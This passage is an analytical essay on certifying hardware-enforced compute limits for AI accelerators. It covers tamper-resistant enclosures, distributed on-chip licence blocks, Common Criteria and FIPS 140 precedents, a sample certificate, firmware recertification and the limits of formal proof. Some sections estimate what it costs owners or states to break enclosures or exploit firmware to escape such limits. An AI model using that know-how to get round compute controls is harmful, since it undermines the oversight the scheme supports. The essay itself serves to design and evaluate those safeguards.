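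Accelerators are awkward to seal because they run hot and break down. NVIDIA's B200 gives off up to 1,200 W of heat, which air or liquid has to carry out of the enclosure without giving an attacker a way in. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days. If one in ten had required a repair inside an enclosure, a sealed rack of 72 GPUs would need opening about 1.4 times a year, and a single sealed GPU about once in 50 years. Smaller enclosures would stay shut for longer, but engineers would have to fit them more closely to each accelerator, which would probably delay deployment. An owner of 100,000 accelerators would also lose 100 working ones a year to false alarms if the yearly false-alarm rate were one in a thousand.

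The best evidence that enclosures work comes from security processors, which give off far less heat than AI accelerators. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, four devices from IBM and Private Machines had the top rating under the US standard FIPS 140. Nobody had publicly broken them, though somebody had broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne still think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. That cost is the figure a certifier would most need for a limit that covers thousands of chips.

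There is little evidence from accelerators themselves. A flexHEG prototype planned in 2024, at under $5,000 per unit, was not intended to meet all the security requirements. Nobody seems to have published a test in which skilled attackers tried to open a sealed data-centre accelerator.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes a design that relies less on a single enclosure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this design as thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip, each of which stops part of the logic unless it receives a valid licence. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks on every chip, although the blocks would be more exposed than a processor in an enclosure. An inspector would also have to confirm that no useful path through the chip's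 layout avoids the blocks, and then that the foundry built that layout.

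## What a certificate could say and who would issue it

Two schemes already certify much of the world's security hardware and software. Common Criteria, an international standard, covers almost any kind of product. FIPS 140-3, which the United States and Canada run jointly, covers the parts of a product that do cryptography. A certificate for an accelerator could reuse a lot from both, although neither deals with limits on AI work.

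### Common Criteria and the EU's version

A developer who wants a Common Criteria certificate first writes a security target, which identifies the exact product and lists its security functions, the threats they counter and the assumptions about its surroundings. A licensed laboratory checks the product against the security target, and a certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. If the security target assumes that nobody will open the case, a product can pass even if someone could defeat its protections by opening the case with a screwdriver.

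Seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, set how much evidence the laboratory needs. Formal evidence becomes compulsory only near the top:

| Level | Design evidence | Formal evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| EAL2 | Outline of the design | None |
| EAL4 | Detailed design and source code | None |
| EAL6 | Structured design in a semiformal notation | A formal model of the security policy, with a proof that the model is secure |
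| EAL7 | As EAL6, with formal descriptions of the functions and main components | As EAL6, with a proof that the formal descriptions agree |

A developer can add individual requirements from a higher level, which is marked with a plus sign, as in EAL4+. Even EAL7 does not require a proof that the source code or circuit matches the design. The PMPChecker proof goes further in that respect, though it covers only one small block.

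The European Union's certification scheme, EUCC, has applied Common Criteria since February 2025. It grades certificates "substantial" or "high" according to how capable an attacker the laboratory considered. The "high" grade starts at the attacker capability considered at EAL4, so a product can earn it without any formal proof.

### Two certified products with proofs

Infineon's SLE 88 was a smart-card processor that kept applications from different suppliers apart in memory. In 2003 von Oheimb, Walter and Lotz modelled its memory management in the proof assistant Isabelle and proved that the model met its security requirements. (The version of Common Criteria then in force required a formal model at EAL5.) They also pointed out that if two virtual addresses lead to the same physical address, a program barred from using one may reach the same memory through the other. The proof did not cover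 the circuit, so a fault like Rocket Chip's lock-bit error could have gone undetected.

The US scheme certified INTEGRITY-178B, an operating system kernel for aircraft, at EAL6+ in 2008. Engineers at Rockwell Collins proved that information passes between its partitions only where the configuration allows. They checked by review, not by proof, that the C code matched their most detailed model. The certificate covered one release of the kernel on one processor card, so it did not apply to a customer with a different card.

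### What AI accelerators hold today

NVIDIA's H100 has a FIPS 140-3 certificate, number 5446, at the second of four levels, according to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, an announcement by Corsec, the consultancy that helped NVIDIA get it. The second level requires that tampering with the hardware leave signs. FIPS 140-3 testing checks things like encryption algorithms and key handling, and does not test whether one customer's program can read another's memory. Even at the fourth level, developers only have to write down what each component expects before it runs and what it guarantees afterwards, without proving that the guarantees hold.

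The H100 probably received its FIPS 140 certificate about 29 months after testing began. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* lists it as under test from 22 February 2024, and atsec's *Cryptographic Testing* dates certificate 5445 to 28 July 2026 and 5461 to 5 August, which suggest that the H100's was issued around then. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that the process takes 18 to 30 months and can cost more than $200,000. By the time the H100 was certified, NVIDIA had been selling the next generation, Blackwell, for well over a year.

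No Blackwell GPU appears in either of the public queues kept by the US agency NIST. Its *Modules In Process List* of 23 November 2026 and *IUT List* of 28 November show no NVIDIA products, though together they omit ten entries. A security module from NVIDIA's Vera server processor was under review until at least early November, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. It may have passed since, or NVIDIA may have withdrawn it or asked NIST not to show it.

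NVIDIA also holds a Common Criteria certificate for a hypervisor that isolates virtual machines on its Orin chip for cars. *Certification Report NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software v6.0.9.3.1* (Brown, 2026) gives the assurance level as EAL4+. The laboratory repeated all of NVIDIA's tests and spent three weeks attacking the software. It found no exploitable flaw, but it made no physical attacks. The requirements listed in sec-certs' *NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software v6.0.9.3.1* include no formal model. One small reason to read certificates closely is that the certification report still contains a template instruction about when to delete a sentence on threats.

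No AI accelerator for data centres seems to hold a certificate that rests on a formal proof of isolation.

### What SL5 asks of an accelerator

The closest thing to a list of requirements comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants AI companies to be able to withstand the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft, assume an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts over several years, with up to $1 billion. Their requirements for accelerators that handle the most sensitive models include these:

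| Requirement | Gap in current products |
|---|---|
| The accelerator denies the host access to sensitive memory, and the host cannot override this | On Blackwell, memory isolation depends on the host processor's secure mode |
| It runs only signed code, including the individual operations that make up a job | On Blackwell, code checks also depend on the host processor, and current products do not stop a host from combining approved operations to leak data |
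| The compute cores and memory resist tampering | Commercial products exclude physical attacks |
| Traffic between accelerators is encrypted | None named |
| A secure element holds the keys with which the chip proves its identity | None named |

Thiergart and colleagues also require the accelerator to remove the host's access before it decrypts data, and to finish encrypting before it restores access. This requirement is nearly the same as the invariant for Huawei's Ascend design. The accelerator requirements describe mechanisms but don't specify what evidence would show that they work. The draft lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

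SL5 is meant for owners who want the security, so as it stands it would not suit a compute limit. In particular, it lets only the manufacturer sign firmware.

### A model certificate for the compute budget

The example here is the four-requester accelerator with a licence for 10^21 operations. A certificate needs to identify it in at least as much detail as NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, which lists supported combinations by GPU, form factor, firmware version, driver version and security mode, because a product name would be too vague. The product and the shortened hashes below are invented.

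| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product | EA-1 accelerator, die revision B2, mask set 14, board revision 3, enclosure E2 |
| Verified design | RTL release 2.3.1, SHA-256 7c1e…90ab |
| Start-up code | Version 1.2, read-only, SHA-256 e05d…1f73 |
| Policy code | Version 1.4.0, SHA-256 3b84…c6d2 |
| Theorems and definitions | Release 9, SHA-256 a917…44e0 |
| Overall claim | At most 10^21 operations under the licence, plus one second's work; each multiplication or addition counts as one |
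| Not covered | The purpose of the work, where its data came from, and work on other chips |

Eight narrower claims support the overall one:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Voided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the guarantee processor can write the counter | Proof, plus an equivalence check on the netlist | The debug port and test mode are off | A change to the checker, interconnect or memory ports |
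| The counter is never lower than the work done | Proof | The proof's list of arithmetic units is complete | Discovery of a unit missing from the list |
| Work stops within one second of the limit | Proof of a deadline in clock cycles, plus tests | The owner cannot slow the guarantee processor's clock alone | A longer measured delay |
| Only the listed policy code runs | Proof about the start-up code, plus voltage tests | Nobody can forge the signatures | A leaked signing key, or a different hash in an attestation report |
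| No reset or power cut restores the budget | Proof, plus power-cut tests | Permanent memory keeps its contents | A total that goes down, or a licence that loads twice |
| The chip matches the verified design | Inspection of sample chips | Other chips came from the same masks and process | An altered sample, or a new mask set or factory |
| Nobody has opened the enclosure | Inspection, plus attack tests on samples | A successful attack costs at least the stated sum per chip | A broken seal, a missed inspection or a cheaper attack |
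| The chip has only one licence, and nobody copied its keys | Trust in the manufacturer and licensing body, plus a public log | The log is complete | An unlogged licence or a copied key |

A single grade such as EAL6 would hide the differences between these rows. Five rest mainly on proof, two on inspection and one on trust. A leaked signing key voids the certificate for every chip that accepts the key, while a broken seal voids it for only one chip. Attestation can reveal a changed hash within minutes, but finding a broken seal takes a visit to the data centre, so the certificate should lapse automatically if an inspection is late.

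### Recertifying after a firmware update

Each existing certificate covers one version. NIST (2025) allows a product to carry the FIPS 140 label only while it uses the validated version of its cryptographic module. If a vendor released new firmware every three months, it would have released nine newer versions by the time a 29-month evaluation finished.

Common Criteria has a shorter process for minor changes to a certified product, but major changes need a new evaluation. EUCC also lets a vendor with an approved patching process release an urgent security fix while the laboratory is still checking it. This helps customers who want to be secure, but it could open a gap in a compute limit, because the "urgent fix" might remove the limit.

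Machine-checked proofs offer a better option for the policy code:

1. The vendor submits the new source code and binary with a repaired proof.
2. The certifier's own computer rechecks the proof and lists every axiom it uses.
3. The computer confirms that the theorem, and all the definitions it depends on, are identical to those on the certificate.
4. If they are, the certifier adds the new hash and sets a date on which the old one expires. If anything differs, people have to review the change.

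The third step guards against a proof that succeeds because somebody weakened the theorem. Judging by the xv6 project, the rest would usually take a few hours at most. If the check took days after an emergency, the licensing body could issue licences for one day's work at a time until the check was done.

Some proposals would change the rules far more often. In *flexHEG*, a talk on guarantee processors, Dalrymple (2025) wants authorities to be able to update policies about every ten minutes, which could mean more than 52,000 updates a year. Nobody could certify each update, so the certificate would have to treat policies as data and depend on a proof that holds for every policy the chip can accept, much as the PMPChecker proof holds for every setting of the registers.

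### Letting evaluators see a secret design

Laboratories already handle secret designs under confidentiality agreements. EAL4 requires the developer to give the evaluator access to the source code, so NVIDIA has presumably done so for its car hypervisor. Brown notes that the full technical report on that evaluation is not public. Confidential review is the easiest option, but everyone else has to trust the laboratory's conclusions.

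Publishing the design lets anyone check it. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA already develop Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips. A company could probably publish its guarantee processor and access checker too, without revealing much of what makes its chips fast. Complete mediation is harder for the public to check, because the proof needs the designs of the interconnect and every port into the memory, which the company may well want to keep secret.

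For the secret part, the company and the evaluators could agree on a public theorem and jointly build a computer to check it. The company would load its RTL, and the computer would output only the result and a hash of the RTL. Cryptography may eventually remove the need for a shared computer. In 2022 Luo and colleagues showed how to convince somebody that a logical formula has no solution without revealing the proof, and they suggested using this to show that secret programs are safe. An SMT solver's result has this form, but nobody seems to have tried this on a whole accelerator.

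Even when a design's hash matches the one on the certificate, someone still has to confirm that the product was built from that design. Britain faced this problem at its Huawei evaluation centre, where staff with British security clearance examined the Chinese company's source code. In 2018 the centre's oversight board reported that it was difficult to confirm that the code being examined was the code used in British networks. Software builds that anyone can reproduce exactly would have solved most of that problem, but a chip also needs physical inspection.

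### Rival states and each other's laboratories

Even friendly governments limit their trust in foreign laboratories. Brown explains that members of the international Common Criteria agreement normally recognize certificates only up to EAL2, so they need not accept the hypervisor's higher-level evaluation. China is not a member.

A machine-checked proof is easier for one state to accept from another than a laboratory report, because each state can rerun the proof on its own computers, with a checker its own engineers wrote, and need not trust whoever produced it. Both sides would still have to agree on the theorem. If part of the RTL stays secret, each would also have to trust the machine that runs the check.

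Rivals need to evaluate tests and inspections jointly. Britain and Norway practised this for nuclear disarmament by building a detector together that showed only a red or green light, so that inspectors could check for a warhead's material without learning its design. For chips, a rival could choose random samples from each shipment and cut them open in its own laboratory. If 1% of the chips were altered, testing about 300 would give a good chance of finding at least one. At $30,000 each, those samples would cost roughly $9 million. That is affordable for a treaty, but the rival would also learn a good deal about how the chips work.

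Joint evaluation could also settle who issues the certificate. Two laboratories, one chosen by each side, could sign each row separately, and the certificate would take effect only with both signatures. Either side could then block it, so the agreement would need a deadline and a procedure for disputes.

### How much proof buys

Dalrymple makes the strongest case for proof, arguing that HACMS, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA, showed that engineers can create software "completely free of exploitable bugs", and that the defender therefore wins in the end. Kathleen Fisher, who led the programme, was a guest on The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update*.

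Its best-known test was in 2015 on Little Bird, an unmanned Boeing helicopter. Engineers had rebuilt part of the helicopter's software around seL4, a small kernel with a proof of correctness. Professional attackers had six weeks and started with access to one partition of the onboard computer. They could not break out of that partition or disrupt the flight, although a similar team could have taken over the original system fairly easily.

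This is good evidence that a small verified kernel can contain a compromised program. It does not quite support Dalrymple's wording, because much of the software had no complete proof and six weeks of failed attacks are a test rather than a proof. The attackers were also trying to get in through software, while the owner of an accelerator can take it apart. Dalrymple acknowledges this and considers it less clear that anyone can secure hardware against physical and electromagnetic attacks.

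In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) supports formal verification as one method among several, but thinks many papers "substantially over-claim". Sceptics also point out that the real world has no complete set of rules to base proofs on. This is a strong objection to proving that an AI system will never cause harm, but a much weaker one to verifying a permission check, because people wrote down all of its rules.

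Two studies suggest that formal verification prevents bugs in the parts it covers, but that verified systems can still fail elsewhere. In 2011 Yang, Chen and colleagues tested C compilers with random programs and found more than 325 bugs. In CompCert, a largely verified compiler, they found errors only in the unverified parts. In 2017 Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues found 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems, none of them in the verified protocols. The bugs came from specifications, verification tools and assumptions about the surrounding software.

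Certificates without proofs can give false assurance too. In 2024 Roche disclosed a timing leak in Infineon's cryptographic library that had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels. A proof that the library computed correct results would also have missed the leak, because the results were correct and finding it required examining the timing.

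The evidence suggests that proofs are very reliable about what they cover, and that attackers will target what they don't cover. Proofs are still valuable for a compute limit, because the remaining attacks are harder to repeat. Suppose a software exploit costs $2 million to develop and a physical attack costs $20,000 per chip. Escaping the limit on 10,000 chips would cost $2 million with the exploit and $200 million with physical attacks. If proofs rule out the exploit, escaping the limit becomes a hundred times more expensive, even with no improvement in the physical defences.
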